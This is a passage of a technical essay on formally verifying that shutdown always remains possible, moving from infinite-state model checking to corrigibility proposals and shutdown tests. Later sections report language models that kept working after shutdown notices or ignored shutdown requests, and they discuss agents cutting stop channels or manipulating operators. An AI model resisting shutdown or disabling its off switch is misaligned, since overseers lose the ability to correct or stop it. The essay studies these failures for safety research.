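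Splitting states shows the same thing in practice. With the groups "negative", "zero" and "positive", there is only a may-transition from "positive" to "zero", because 1 can step to 0 but 2 cannot. Giving 1 its own group moves the problem to 2, giving 2 its own group moves it to 3, and so on without end.

Dams and Namjoshi let x start at any value and prove the result for EF x=0 alone, so the difficulty comes from the existential half of the requirement. Adding fairness conditions to the abstract model is enough to guarantee that a suitable finite model exists for universal properties, but it does not remove this difficulty. Shoham and Grumberg's hyper-transitions do not help either. Each round of their backward search adds at least one abstract state, so the search ends within n rounds and the same bound applies.

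Existential claims can fail in this way even when they do not require the system to reach anything. Another of Dams and Namjoshi's examples has one-way corridors of every length, in which every state has the label p except the last, which has the label q. The claim is that p holds on some path for as long as q does not. A finite model has to put the entrances of infinitely many corridors into one abstract state. A path of must-transitions from that state would reach q after some fixed number of steps or never, and most of the corridors do neither.

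### A proof in one line

The ranking function |x| proves that 0 always remains reachable, which the finite models cannot prove. If x is not 0, one of the two available steps lowers |x| by 1. The certificate has the same form as for a finite model, with I as the set of all integers and r(x) = |x|. It works because the rank can take infinitely many values.

A reviewer cannot check infinitely many states one at a time, so the engineer has to write I and r as formulas and have a theorem prover check the two conditions for all states at once. The check is easier if the engineer also specifies which step to take. In this example, the step is to subtract 1 from x when it is positive and add 1 when it is negative.

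As in a finite model, suitable I and r exist whenever AG EF off is true, but there may be no formula for them, or no proof that the formula is right. If every true case had a certificate that a program could check, a tool could confirm every true case by trying all possible certificates in turn. The machine with the off switch shows that no tool can confirm every true case. The extra rule in Lamport's method has the same limit.

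### What focus steps add

Dams and Namjoshi repair the finite models by adding focus steps, which split an abstract state into cases during the proof. Three abstract states are then enough for the integer: "any x", "x is 0" and "x is not 0". A focus step splits "any x" into the other two. A must-transition leads from "x is not 0" back to "any x", because every nonzero integer has a step to some integer. The model can stay finite because none of the three states records how far x is from 0.

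This model includes a fairness condition to exclude an endless loop between "any x" and "x is not 0". A proof that the model describes the program must then show that the program can always choose steps that get out of the loop. Moving towards 0 does so because |x| keeps falling. The ranking argument is therefore still needed, but now as part of this proof.

Dams and Namjoshi prove that such a model exists for every system and every CTL property true of it, and that its size is proportional to the length of the formula. This does not conflict with undecidability, because they build the model from the formula alone, and showing that it fits a given program is as hard as proving the property directly.

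Hyper-transitions, which resemble focus steps, are not enough because Shoham and Grumberg's models have no fairness condition and so cannot exclude the endless loop.

### Tools that search for the proof

*Reasoning about nondeterminism in programs* (Cook and Koskinen, 2013) automated a method that turns claims about some path into claims about all paths. To prove EF off, the tool looks for a restriction on the program's choices under which every remaining path reaches off. For the integer, the restriction would be that x moves only towards 0. The restriction must also leave the program able to keep running, because a claim about all paths is trivially true if no paths are left.

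Cook, Khlaaf and Piterman (2014), in *Faster Temporal Reasoning for Infinite-State Programs*, took a different route when they extended T2, an open-source program verifier. In their worked example, a program sets y to 0 and x to an arbitrary integer. While x is 0 or less, each pass through a loop either adds 1 to x or leaves it alone. After the loop, the program sets y to 1. The program could stay in the loop for ever, so y=1 is not inevitable, but AG EF y=1 is true. The tool proves this as follows:

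1. It has a safety prover attempt the opposite of EF y=1, namely that y is never 1. The attempt fails, and the counterexample is a path to y=1.
2. Working backwards along this path, it computes a condition for each program location under which y=1 is reachable. The conditions are y=0 in the loop and x>0 after it.
3. It rules out the paths already covered and repeats the first two steps until the prover finds no more.
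4. It checks that the conditions hold in every reachable state, which is an ordinary safety claim.

A single path works only for some values of x. The program needs six additions from −5 and seven from −6, so T2 could keep finding longer paths forever. When T2 detects that this may be happening, it drops from the condition every variable that the path changes. The broader condition may be wrong, so T2 checks it separately and reports an error if the check fails.

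Cook and colleagues compared T2 with Cook and Koskinen's tool and with one by Beyene and others, which uses the Horn clauses described below. The programs came from Windows, the PostgreSQL database server and a software-update system. Five of the properties have the AG EF form. The table gives running times in seconds, with a limit of 3,000.

| Program | Lines | Property | Cook and Koskinen | Beyene and others | T2 |
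|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windows fragment 1 | 29 | AG(a=1 → EF r=1) | 9.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Windows fragment 2 | 58 | AG(s=1 → EF u=1) | 3.7 | 1.3 | not proved |
| Windows fragment 3 | 370 | AG(a=1 → EF r=1) | 90.0 | 35.45 | 6.8 |
| Windows fragment 5 | 58 | AG EF w≥1 | timeout | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| PostgreSQL | 90 | AG EF w=1 | timeout | 0.7 | 2.0 |

T2 was the fastest on the 370-line program, but Beyene's tool was slightly faster on two of the small ones. Cook and colleagues say fragment 2 needs a fairness assumption, which none of the three tools supports, so T2's result there is probably not a weakness of the tool. They also say it is unclear how the older tools verified the fragment. Cook and Koskinen acknowledged a bug in their tool.

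More seriously, none of the tools directly handles the heap, the memory a program allocates as it runs, so the comparison used over-approximated versions of programs that use it. Cook and colleagues warn that this can make existential results unsound. A tool could then report that AG EF off holds when it does not, for the same reason that merging C1 and C2 hides the trap in Model B. T2 also did not support recursion or concurrency, which many real systems use.

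### Leaving the certificate to a solver

"CTL* Verification and Synthesis using Existential Horn Clauses" (Carelli and Grumberg, 2024) translates the whole question into logical clauses with unknown sets and relations, which a solver tries to find. For AG EF off, the clauses amount to the ranking certificate, with an unknown relation, "closer to off", in place of a number. An extra clause requires that no infinite sequence of states keeps getting closer. The clauses are existential because each state needs only at least one step that gets closer. Ordinary Horn clauses, which many tools use to prove safety, cannot express this.

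Carelli and Grumberg prove that if the clauses have a solution, the program satisfies the property. They also prove the converse, but the solution may not be expressible as a formula in the solver's logic, so the solver can still fail on a property the program satisfies. Their evidence is a case study without timings. In one part, a user directs three robots moving on a plane. All three must never be in the same place at once, but the user must be able to make any two of them meet infinitely often.

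The same method can fill gaps in an unfinished program. An engineer could leave the recovery step blank and have the solver look for a condition or assignment that makes AG EF off true.

### Grouping states that differ only in distance

The system needs more steps to reach 0 from 9 than from 5, but it can otherwise do the same things from both. A stutter-insensitive bisimulation puts such states in one group because it ignores how many steps a path spends inside a group. For the integer x, the groups "negative", "zero" and "positive" are enough, provided that a ranking function, here again |x|, shows that the system can leave "positive" for "zero" from every state in the group. The resulting three-state model satisfies AG EF x=0, so the original integer system does too. A result for a formula with a step limit would not carry over, because the model doesn't record the number of steps.

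*Branching Bisimulation Learning* (Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2025) presents a program that finds such groups automatically. One part of the program proposes groups and ranking functions that fit a sample of states. Another part checks the proposal against all states and adds any two states it finds that violate the conditions to the sample for the next attempt. Once a proposal passes, nuXmv checks the finite model.

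They compared this method with T2 on those T2 benchmarks that they could translate reliably. Four of the properties have the AG EF form:

| Property | T2 (s) | Bisimulation learning (s) |
|---|---|---|
| AG(a=1 → EF r=1) | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| AG(s=1 → EF u=1) | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| AG EF w≥1 | 3.64 | 0.33 |
| AG EF w=1 | 0.43 | 0.68 |

Only the third difference is large enough to matter in practice. Learning had a clearer advantage on more complicated formulas outside CTL, where T2 often exceeded the 500-second limit. Learning failed on one program for which T2 checked all four formulas in under 8 seconds each. The results for one property of the trap form, EF(a=1 ∧ AG r≠1), are inconsistent, with the new method taking 1.31 seconds in one table and timing out in another.

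For the first property in the table, Abate and colleagues also limited the range of the variables and ran nuXmv on the resulting finite versions. It took 0.04 seconds with 2⁹ states and 65 seconds with 2¹⁵, and ran out of time with 2¹⁷. The learning method handled the version with unlimited integers in about 0.3 seconds. So even for real computers, whose finite memory makes the problem decidable in principle, a proof about all integers can be much faster than a search through a large range of them.

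The method requires a fixed limit on the number of steps out of any state, and it can succeed only if a finite set of groups exists, which labels can prevent. If the labels in the integer example also record whether x is odd or even, a path to 0 must change labels more times from 9 than from 5, so no finite set of groups is enough. Dams and Namjoshi use a similar alternating pattern to show that abstractions of this kind are incomplete. An engineer should therefore keep only the labels that the formula mentions.

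### Systems for which the question is decidable

For some restricted kinds of infinite-state system, a program can always decide whether AG EF off holds. *Regular Model Checking for Systems with Effectively Regular Reachability Relation* (Esparza and Krasotin, 2025) studies systems whose states are words. In one example, a word describes a row of cells, each of which may hold a token. A step moves a token to a neighbouring cell, where it merges with any token already there. The row can have any length, so there are infinitely many states, but if it starts with at least one token, the system can always reach a state with exactly one.

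In such a system, a finite automaton recognises the starting states. A transducer, which is an automaton that reads two words side by side, recognises the pairs of states with a step between them. These systems can imitate any computer program, so the question is undecidable for them in general. It becomes decidable if the engineer also has a transducer for the pairs of states with a path of any length between them. The tool then has to check only whether one regular set, the reachable states, lies inside another, the states that can reach the target:

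Reach(starting states) ⊆ Reach⁻¹(target)

This check is PSPACE-complete in the size of the automata. It covers pushdown systems because the required transducer is computable for them. Pushdown systems have a finite controller and an unlimited stack, and can model recursive function calls. Even with this transducer, it remains undecidable whether every run reaches the target. For these systems, it is easier to verify that shutdown always remains possible than that it eventually happens.

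For many other systems, a tool can compute only an over-approximation of which states are reachable from which. Using this over-approximation on both sides of the comparison could produce a false pass, since it might include ways back that do not exist. Esparza and Krasotin show that a pass is reliable if the tool computes the right-hand side exactly and over-approximates only the left-hand side, though a failure may still be a false alarm.

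Petri nets are a common model of resources and parallel processes. A net has several counters that cannot go below zero, and each transition subtracts fixed amounts from some counters and adds fixed amounts to others. A net cannot test whether a counter is exactly zero. With that ability, it could simulate any program.

Petri net researchers call a target that always remains reachable a "home space". *On the Home-Space Problem for Petri Nets and its Ackermannian Complexity* (2022) proves that a program can decide whether a target is a home space if the target and the set of starting states are both semilinear, meaning that they can be defined by formulas that use only addition and comparison of whole numbers. A 1989 result covered only a single starting state and a narrower class of targets.

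The problem is Ackermann-complete, so the worst-case running time grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials, though a particular net may be easy. Deciding whether a net can reach one given state from another is also Ackermann-complete, so by this measure the full requirement is no harder than plain reachability.

A designer can also make the requirement true by construction. *Invariants and Home Spaces in Transition Systems and Petri Nets* (2023) notes that the initial state often represents an idle system and should then be a home state, and that a reset function usually guarantees this. The simplest model of that function adds a transition from every reachable state to the initial state. AG EF initial is then true whatever else the model contains, so checking it provides no evidence that the real reset works in every state, which the engineer has to establish separately.

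*CTL* Model Checking on Infinite Families of Finite-State Labeled Transition Systems* (2026) deals with infinitely many finite systems instead of one infinite system. A graph grammar, a set of rules for building graphs, describes the family, and the algorithm extends the usual labelling of states to check the family as a whole. This method could suit a product sold in an unlimited number of configurations, each of which needs a way to shut down.

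### Bounded horizons

If none of these methods gives an answer, an engineer can limit the search. A tool explores every state within m steps of the start and checks whether each one can reach off in at most k steps. If every state has finitely many successors, the search always ends, but its result neither proves nor disproves AG EF off.

Even if every explored state has a short enough path, there may be a trap beyond them. The machine that disables its off switch when Q halts would pass with any m smaller than Q's running time, which may be a billion steps. Increasing m does not give assurance in general, because no computable formula gives a large enough m for every program.

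An explored state with no path to an off state within k steps may still have a longer one. With k = 10, the integer 11 fails the test although it can reach 0 in 11 steps. Proving that a state is a trap still requires a set of states that contains it, has no off state, and has no step leading out. If every explored state passes the test, the search proves recoverability only if no step leads out of the explored states, which means the reachable part of the model is finite.

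When the requirement includes a step limit, *Resilience of Well-structured Graph Transformation Systems* also covers the problem of whether a single limit works for all reachable bad states. A finite model that satisfies AG EF off always has such a limit, but the integer example does not, because every k fails for large enough x. An operator may care more that no limit exists than that AG EF x=0 holds.

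A bounded check covers every reachable state only if something stops each run at the horizon. Suppose a supervisor outside the system ends every session after m steps and restores the starting state. No session then leaves the explored states, so the check shows that shutdown is always possible within k steps, provided that m leaves room for those k steps. But the supervisor must be able to end the session whatever the system has done, so the engineer has to include the supervisor in the model and check that the system cannot disable it.

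## What the requirement adds to corrigibility, and what it leaves out

An engineer who relies on an outside supervisor to end each session assumes that the agent cannot or will not disable the supervisor. AI safety researchers study the second case, in which the agent could disable the supervisor but does not, under the name corrigibility. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists outside correction in at least four ways. Some of these have rough counterparts in CTL.

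| A corrigible agent | Nearest formula |
|---|---|
| tolerates, and preferably assists, attempts to alter it or turn it off | AG(request → AF off) |
| does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers | none |
| tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least reports them | AG(cut → AF(repaired ∨ reported)) |
| preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down | AG EF off |

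The last row includes any agents that the original agent creates, so "off" should be true only when those have stopped too. That row is about the programmers' own ability, so AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off matches it more closely if the agent might resist. The formula in the third row is stricter than the text because AF allows no exceptions, while the text describes only a tendency to repair things.

Soares and colleagues then narrow the problem to an agent with a shutdown button. They look for a utility function (a numerical score for outcomes, whose expected value the agent maximises) that gives the agent five properties. The agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no incentive to prevent a press, have no incentive to cause one, create only agents that also obey, and otherwise pursue its task. CTL has no counterpart to the two properties about incentives, because a transition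 system contains the steps an agent can take but not its reasons for taking them.

### An agent that refuses and an agent that obeys

Suppose a machine has three states: working (W), request pending (Q) and off (O). In W or Q, the operator can pull a breaker, which moves the machine to O. The agent running the machine refuses every request, which returns the machine from Q to W. AG EF off holds because of the breaker, and since the operator controls the breaker, AG ⟨⟨operator⟩⟩F off holds too. But AG(request → AF off) is false, because the machine never turns off if the operator keeps making requests and never pulls the breaker.

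A second machine has no breaker. Its agent obeys every request it receives but can permanently cut the stop channel, after which no requests arrive. As in the earlier version of Model B with a request state, AG(request → AF off) is true and AG EF off is false. If the operator restarts the machine after each shutdown, this agent could obey a hundred requests in a row and then cut the channel.

The second agent passes the obedience check only because "request" is true when the machine receives a request. It is better to make "request" true when the operator presses the button. The operator can still press the button after the cut, but nothing happens, so the formula fails. With this label, an engineer can get recoverability from obedience by checking one more formula, AG EF request, which means that a request always remains possible. From any reachable state, some path then leads to a request,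 and obedience ensures that every path from there leads to off.

None of these formulas rules out manipulation. If an agent persuades its operator never to press the button, the model still contains the step from W to Q, so every formula that was true before is still true.

The formulas also don't distinguish an agent that has no wish to resist shutdown from one that would resist if it could. Soares and colleagues think it unwise to build the second kind, because an agent smarter than its creators might get around limits they had thought solid. It would do so by finding a step that is missing from the checked model, and the proof would then no longer apply. But if the model is accurate, the proof holds whatever the agent wants, which is useful while nobody can reliably check what an agent wants.

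### Utility indifference

*Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a hypothetical person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI if it turns against humanity. The AI might respond by taking control of the detonator or the person, so Armstrong asks what would happen if the AI were indifferent to the explosion.

A fixed reward for shutting down does not reliably make an agent indifferent to being shut down. Suppose finishing the task is worth 10, shutting down is worth c, and somebody will press the shutdown button with probability 1/2. If the agent doesn't interfere, its expected value is 5 + c/2. If it can give up 1 unit of task value to prevent a press, it gets 9, so it does this when c is below 8. If it can give up 1 unit of task value to make a press certain, it gets c, because the lost task value matters only if it keeps working. It therefore causes its own shutdown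 when c is above 10. The right value of c also changes whenever the agent's expected value from the task does.

Utility indifference recalculates the reward for each action. The agent receives its task utility U_N if nobody presses the button, and otherwise a shutdown utility U_S plus a correction f(a), where a is the action it took beforehand:

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

Both cases now have the same expected value, E[U_N | no press; a]. The agent therefore plans as though nobody will ever press the button. After a press, f(a) can no longer change, so the agent maximises U_S and shuts down as far as it still can.

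Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists as one aim of this research that the AI should want to preserve the switch. The formula above does not achieve this. Soares and colleagues prove that the agent will not accept even the smallest loss on its task to stay able to shut down. In their example, the agent writes control software for heavy machinery and has no reason to make the machinery respond to a stop command. In Model B, the agent would enter C2 if that saved a second of work. Utility indifference therefore does not guarantee AG EF off. If "off" includes the machinery, it does not guarantee AG(request → AF off) either.

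It can also make the agent seek shutdown. Suppose a coin toss is worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But if the agent builds an arm that presses the shutdown button after tails, every case without a press is one where the coin landed heads, so the expected value rises to 10. The arm does not violate AG EF off, since it only adds a path to off. By the same reasoning, the agent would dismantle a device that pressed the button after heads, which would remove a path to off.

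### Preferences only between runs of the same length

In a 2024 paper, Thornley gives a theorem about why the shutdown problem is hard. Under six assumptions about an agent's preferences and choices, the agent will try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects after avoiding a press to what it expects after a press, and will try to cause a press if it has the opposite preference.

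Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, proposes agents that have preferences only between same-length trajectories (POST), where a trajectory is a complete run of the agent. Such an agent may prefer making ten tools in an hour to making five in an hour, but it has no preference between any one-hour run and any two-hour run. Thornley proves that POST and some further conditions imply Neutrality+, meaning that the agent maximises expected utility while ignoring how likely each run length is. The hope, stated in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, is that the agent will not spend resources to resist shutdown.

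By the same reasoning, the agent will not spend resources to keep shutdown possible. If cutting the stop channel makes the work go slightly better however long the agent runs before shutdown, a neutral agent cuts it, because it ignores the lower chance of an early shutdown. POST therefore leaves the same gap as utility indifference. Its one advantage here is that the agent would not spend resources to hide the damage either, so an operator would have a better chance of noticing it in time.

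Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, train reinforcement-learning agents and language models along these lines. Their reward function penalises an agent for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, so the agent learns to vary the length at random. In the reinforcement-learning tests, the agent moves around a grid collecting coins and can press a button that delays the end of the run. Two scores measure the result:

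- Neutrality is the entropy of the run lengths, −Σ Pr(l) log₂ Pr(l). With two possible lengths it is highest, at 1, when the agent chooses each half the time.
- Usefulness is the number of coins the agent collects as a share of the most it could collect in a run of that length, averaged over lengths.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures. Every run on the grid ends after a limited number of moves, so every run reaches off, and both AG EF off and AG(request → AF off) hold whatever the agent learns. The experiment concerns the incentive to influence shutdown, which neither formula covers.

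Thorstad objects that the method makes agents less capable. If a run of two moves yields a few coins and a run of five yields far more, a neutral agent still chooses the short run half the time, and the loss has no upper limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that their Usefulness score differs from ordinary usefulness. But an agent that prolongs its run whenever more time is valuable has the incentive that POST is meant to remove, so the approach can't avoid some loss. Thorstad doubts that the danger of agents resisting shutdown is great enough to justify that loss.

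Goldstein and Robinson (2024), in *Shutdown-seeking AI*, go further and make shutdown the agent's goal. Unlike the agents above, such an agent has a reason to keep shutdown possible. It also has a reason to manipulate people into shutting it down, perhaps by doing harm. Soares and colleagues raised this objection, which Goldstein and Robinson consider less serious than it looks.

### Shutdown instructability

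Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, describe Taylor's causal indifference, an earlier repair of utility indifference. The agent scores each plan by adding how well it would do the task in a world with no shutdown request and how well it would shut down in a world with one. It takes both worlds as given, even if the plan would change the chance of a request. The agent therefore gains nothing by influencing the request, but it now has a reason to stay able to obey and to avoid creating agents that won't.

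Their own contribution is a standard for judging such designs. A policy is shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- Obedience: if the human requested shutdown, the system and any agents it created would shut down with probability 1.
- Vigilance: the agent ensures that the human requests shutdown whenever, given what the human knows, shutting down has a better expected result than continuing.
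- Caution: the expected result of shutting down is no worse than a neutral level, so the agent cannot avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Carey and Everitt prove that a policy meeting all three has an expected value of at least zero for the human.

Obedience covers what would happen if the human made a request, even if the human never makes one. The paper also defines a weaker version that covers only requests the human actually makes, which an agent can satisfy by preventing requests. AG(request → AF off) has the same loophole. The full version closes it, because an agent that cuts the communication channel violates obedience by ensuring that a request would have no effect. The definition deals with a single request, but it can be applied at each time step. If it holds at every reachable state, and the human is free to make a request there, AG EF off follows.

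Unlike the formulas, the other two conditions, vigilance and caution, prevent an agent from escaping shutdown by making threats, lying or withholding information. The agent can still manipulate people about other things. In Carey and Everitt's example, an agent cures cancer while manipulating the human into giving it more computing power. A vigilant human would let it continue because the good outweighs the harm.

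The standard is hard to apply because vigilance and caution refer to the human's true utility function. The paper acknowledges that if designers had that function, they could instead build an agent that maximised it. None of the earlier algorithms that Carey and Everitt examine meets the standard without strong assumptions. In one of their test cases, utility indifference and causal indifference both lead the agent to manipulate its operator.

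### Nayebi's ordered utilities

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the off switch a utility function of its own. In each round of the game studied there, an assistant can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait for the human to answer "on" or "off". The assistant maximises a weighted sum of five utilities:

1. Deference, U₁: +1 for waiting and −1 for acting or switching off without waiting.
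2. Switch access, U₂: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness, U₃: +1 if everything the assistant tells the human is true and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact, U₄: a penalty, based on a method called attainable utility preservation, for changing how well various other goals could be achieved.
5. The task, U₅: a value between −B and B.

The weights decrease from α₁ to α₅, with gaps between them. One condition, α₁ > α₃ + α₄/2 + Bα₅, ensures that no success at the task can make up for acting without approval.

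The switch-access term is

U₂ = −| E_before[F] − E_after[F] |

where F is 1 in a state if an "off" answer would shut the system down and 0 if it would not. The expectations use the assistant's beliefs before and after the round. If the assistant is certain that the switch works, and an action lowers the chance to 70%, then U₂ is −0.3.

No other proposal here puts the preservation of shutdown so directly into what the agent maximises. But F depends on what an "off" answer would do now, whereas EF off requires only that some path leads to "off". In Model A, F would be 0 in C, although a repair leads back to W. The term therefore discourages even temporary cuts, and an operator may welcome this effect. However, it penalises increases in F as well as decreases, so it penalises mending a broken switch as much as breaking a working one, which conflicts with the third part of Soares and colleagues'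 definition. A designer could avoid the conflict by penalising only decreases.

The definition of F also has a flaw. Nayebi defines the shutdown states as all states that follow an "off" move or an "off" answer, and then sets F to 1 if an "off" answer leads to a shutdown state. An "off" answer therefore always leads to a shutdown state, even if it has no effect on the machine, so F is always 1 and U₂ is always 0. Specifying the shutdown states independently, as the label "off" does in a transition system, would fix this. But then an action that the human approved might break the switch. Nayebi's proof assumes that waiting never breaks it, so the proof would need a further condition on α₂.

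In the first theorem, which covers a single round, every optimal assistant waits for approval, tells the truth, keeps its impact to a minimum and, within those limits, pursues the task. If the switch works, an assistant that always waits gives the operator a chance to shut it down before every action. This guarantee is stronger than AG EF off, but it requires a person to approve everything the assistant does. It also does not make the assistant beneficial. Nayebi gives the example of a fully corrigible assistant that does harm because its overseer always answers "on".

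The second theorem allows for utilities that the system has learned imperfectly. If ε_model is the largest error in the learned total and ε_ctrl is how far the assistant's plan falls short of the best one, the chance of an unsafe choice in one round is at most

(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃)(ε_ctrl + 4ε_model)

where the Δs are safety margins that the designer sets through the weights.

The third theorem extends this to T rounds and to new agents that inherit the same utilities. Its bound is much weaker because it multiplies the error by 1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(T−1), where γ is the discount factor, the share of its value that a reward keeps when delayed by one round. The theorem also requires every margin to exceed 2γM/(1 − γ), where M is the sum of the maximum weighted utilities. The third margin is smaller than α₄, while M is more than 4α₄, so γ must be below 1/9. (Nayebi gives a limit of 1/3 for this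 margin but overlooks that the three larger weights also count towards M.) Over ten rounds the multiplier is then more than 9⁹, or about 387 million, so the bound is informative only if the errors are tiny. Nayebi proposes clipping rewards when the discount factor is too high for the condition.

The same theorem covers gradual loss of control, measured by a meter that runs from 0 to 1. If no unsafe choice occurs, the probability that the meter passes λ within T rounds is at most exp(−λ²/2T). For λ = 0.5 and T = 10, the bound is about 99%, so it rules out very little.

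### Agents that somebody has modified

An attacker might overwrite the five utilities, so Nayebi asks whether a program could inspect an arbitrary modified agent and decide whether the agent will ever violate corrigibility. No program can do this for every agent. The proof is similar to the earlier one for AG EF off and uses an agent that violates corrigibility if and only if a given program halts.

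The misbehaviour in this proof is a single visible action. Deciding whether a modified agent always leaves a way to shut it down is harder still, because AG EF off is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy. Nayebi also proves that the problem remains undecidable for agents and environments that can consult an oversight protocol at any fixed level of the hierarchy. (The paper assigns the set of agents that ever misbehave to Π at the next level up, but "ever misbehaves" is a "there is" claim and so belongs to Σ.)

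Verification is easier over a limited number of steps. Nayebi states that a randomised program can decide in polynomial time whether the probability of a violation within that limit is zero. The result can also come with a proof that reveals nothing about the agent except whether it is safe, so a company could keep its model private.

Sampling runs cannot show that the probability of a violation is exactly zero. An agent that misbehaves only after guessing a 100-digit number would pass any feasible number of trials. Deciding whether the probability is exactly zero is in general as hard as deciding whether a logical formula has no solution, and nobody knows a fast way to do that. It is safer to read the result as a way to show that violations within H steps are rare. Because the check covers only H steps, it also misses an agent that waits until step H + 1 to cut its stop channel.

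### Which circumstances should count

Thorstad argues that whether an agent ought to shut down depends on the circumstances. For arguments about existential risk, the relevant agents are those whose actions would otherwise lead to an existential catastrophe. With "danger" as a label for those circumstances, the duty to obey becomes

AG((danger ∧ request) → AF off)

Thorstad also drops the rule against causing shutdown requests, since an agent on course for catastrophe perhaps should encourage people to stop it.

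On this narrower problem, Thorstad finds the usual reasons for expecting resistance incomplete. One is that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, but agents may have several goals, including respect for human preferences, and a catastrophe would defeat many of them. Another is Thornley's theorem, which describes an agent that nobody has yet asked to stop. A request is evidence that something is wrong, so an agent that would rather continue may still prefer to stop once asked. Thorstad compares this to a dog that wants to eat something disgusting but drops it when told to.

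Narrowing the duty to obey is reasonable because switching off abruptly can do damage, as in Carey and Everitt's example of a system in charge of an electricity network. Narrowing the duty to preserve shutdown, however, changes little, because AG(danger → EF off) permits a trap only if no dangerous state can arise once the system is in it. An agent that cuts its shutdown channel when there is no danger still violates the formula if danger could come later, and engineers can seldom rule that out for a system capable of causing a catastrophe.

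Somebody also has to decide when a situation counts as dangerous. If the agent decides, it may refuse the requests that matter most, because an agent with a mistaken view of its work will not see the danger. Thorstad answers that the request itself should change the agent's mind, but that works only if the agent trusts the person asking. Carey and Everitt report that agents designed to learn human preferences can ignore instructions if their initial assumptions are wrong or the human does not behave rationally enough.

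### What shutdown tests measure

The best-known test comes from Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish of Palisade Research, who released it in 2025 and published it in a journal in 2026. As Thorstad describes it, thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems. Partway through, each model learned that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. A model counted as resisting if it went on to answer further problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

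Instructing models in the prompt to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Specifying that shutdown should go ahead even if it interfered with the task reduced Grok 4's rate only to 67%, while giving shutdown priority over every other instruction reduced it to 2%.

The test is relevant to AG(request → AF off), the requirement that every shutdown request eventually leads to shutdown. It is also relevant to preservation, because the models could access the shutdown mechanism. It does not show that the whole set-up violated AG EF off, the requirement that shutdown always remains possible, since the researchers could presumably have ended any run from outside.

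Thorstad regards this as weak evidence about catastrophes. There was only one task, it was harmless, and most of the resistance that remained after the instructions came from one model. In a follow-up at Google DeepMind, Rajamanoharan and Nanda eliminated the resistance in three leading models by telling them either how to comply or why the shutdown was happening.

*ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) meets some of these objections. The researchers inserted shutdown requests into recordings of agents working on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, two sets of programming and computer tasks, and of real developers' sessions from a collection called SWE-chat. They then gave each history to a model and recorded its response. They tested seven models on 50 tasks or sessions from each of the three sources, with six kinds of request at ten points in each, for 63,000 tests in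 total. The models could check a digital signature to see whether a request was genuine.

Overall, models failed to comply most often on Terminal-Bench 2, in 3.6% of tests, compared with 1.4% for the SWE-chat sessions and 0.8% for SWE-bench Verified. Before adding the signature check, the researchers had run a smaller version of the Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench tests, in which rates were mostly higher. They had also planted fake requests in files and query results that the agent read. The right response to these requests is to carry on working.

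| Model | SWE-chat, with check (% not complying) | Terminal-Bench 2, with check (%) | Terminal-Bench 2, no check (%) | Fake requests obeyed, of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.1 | 11.7 | 47.5 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7 | 8.5 | 6.7 | 5 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 29.1 | 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 | 1.1 | 4.0 | 26 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0 | 0.4 | 7.3 | 15 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0 | 0.3 | 3.7 | 12 |
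| Fable 5 | 0 | 0.0 | 23.0 | 1 |

The last two columns show that high compliance is not always good. Without a way to check who was asking, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for most genuine requests and most fake ones, while Qwen ignored every fake request and almost half the genuine ones. In AG(request → AF off), "request" should therefore mean a request from someone entitled to make it, and the agent needs some way to tell whether the requester is entitled.

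Doubt about the sender does not explain all the failures, since 60.8% of those on SWE-chat came after the model received confirmation that the request was genuine. Some models responded that the task came first or that they had nearly finished. Grok 4.6 complied almost every time with the check in place, so the pattern is not confined to the model family that stood out in Palisade's test. Like that test, though, ShutdownMod involved no catastrophic stakes.

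Biyani and colleagues point out that their method tests whether an agent complies with shutdown requests, not whether it prevents them. An agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score. The test therefore bears on AG(request → AF off) and not on AG EF off. Even for the first formula, it covers only the model's immediate response, because the researchers blocked any commands the model proposed, and a reply agreeing to stop does not prove that a process has ended. Since the formula is about all paths, a single failure refutes it but no number of successes can prove it, so Fable 5's score of 0.0% on Terminal-Bench 2 does not settle whether it holds.

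Biyani and colleagues suggest testing preservation by placing the shutdown mechanism inside the task environment, where an agent could tamper with it. To test AG EF off, testers would have to try the mechanism after the agent had worked for a while, whether or not anyone had mentioned shutdown. If it failed, they would need to find out whether anybody could repair it, because a broken switch could correspond to either Model A's state C or Model B's C2.

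## Side-effect penalties as graded recoverability

AG EF off is either true or false of a system. Researchers who train agents by reinforcement learning often instead use a penalty, such as Nayebi's low-impact utility, that grows as the agent destroys more options. They use penalties partly because useful work often includes an irreversible step. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the example of making an omelette. An agent that must always be able to return to its starting state can't break an egg, even when the task requires it. A penalty can be low enough that the agent still breaks the eggs but high enough that it walks around a vase to avoid breaking it.

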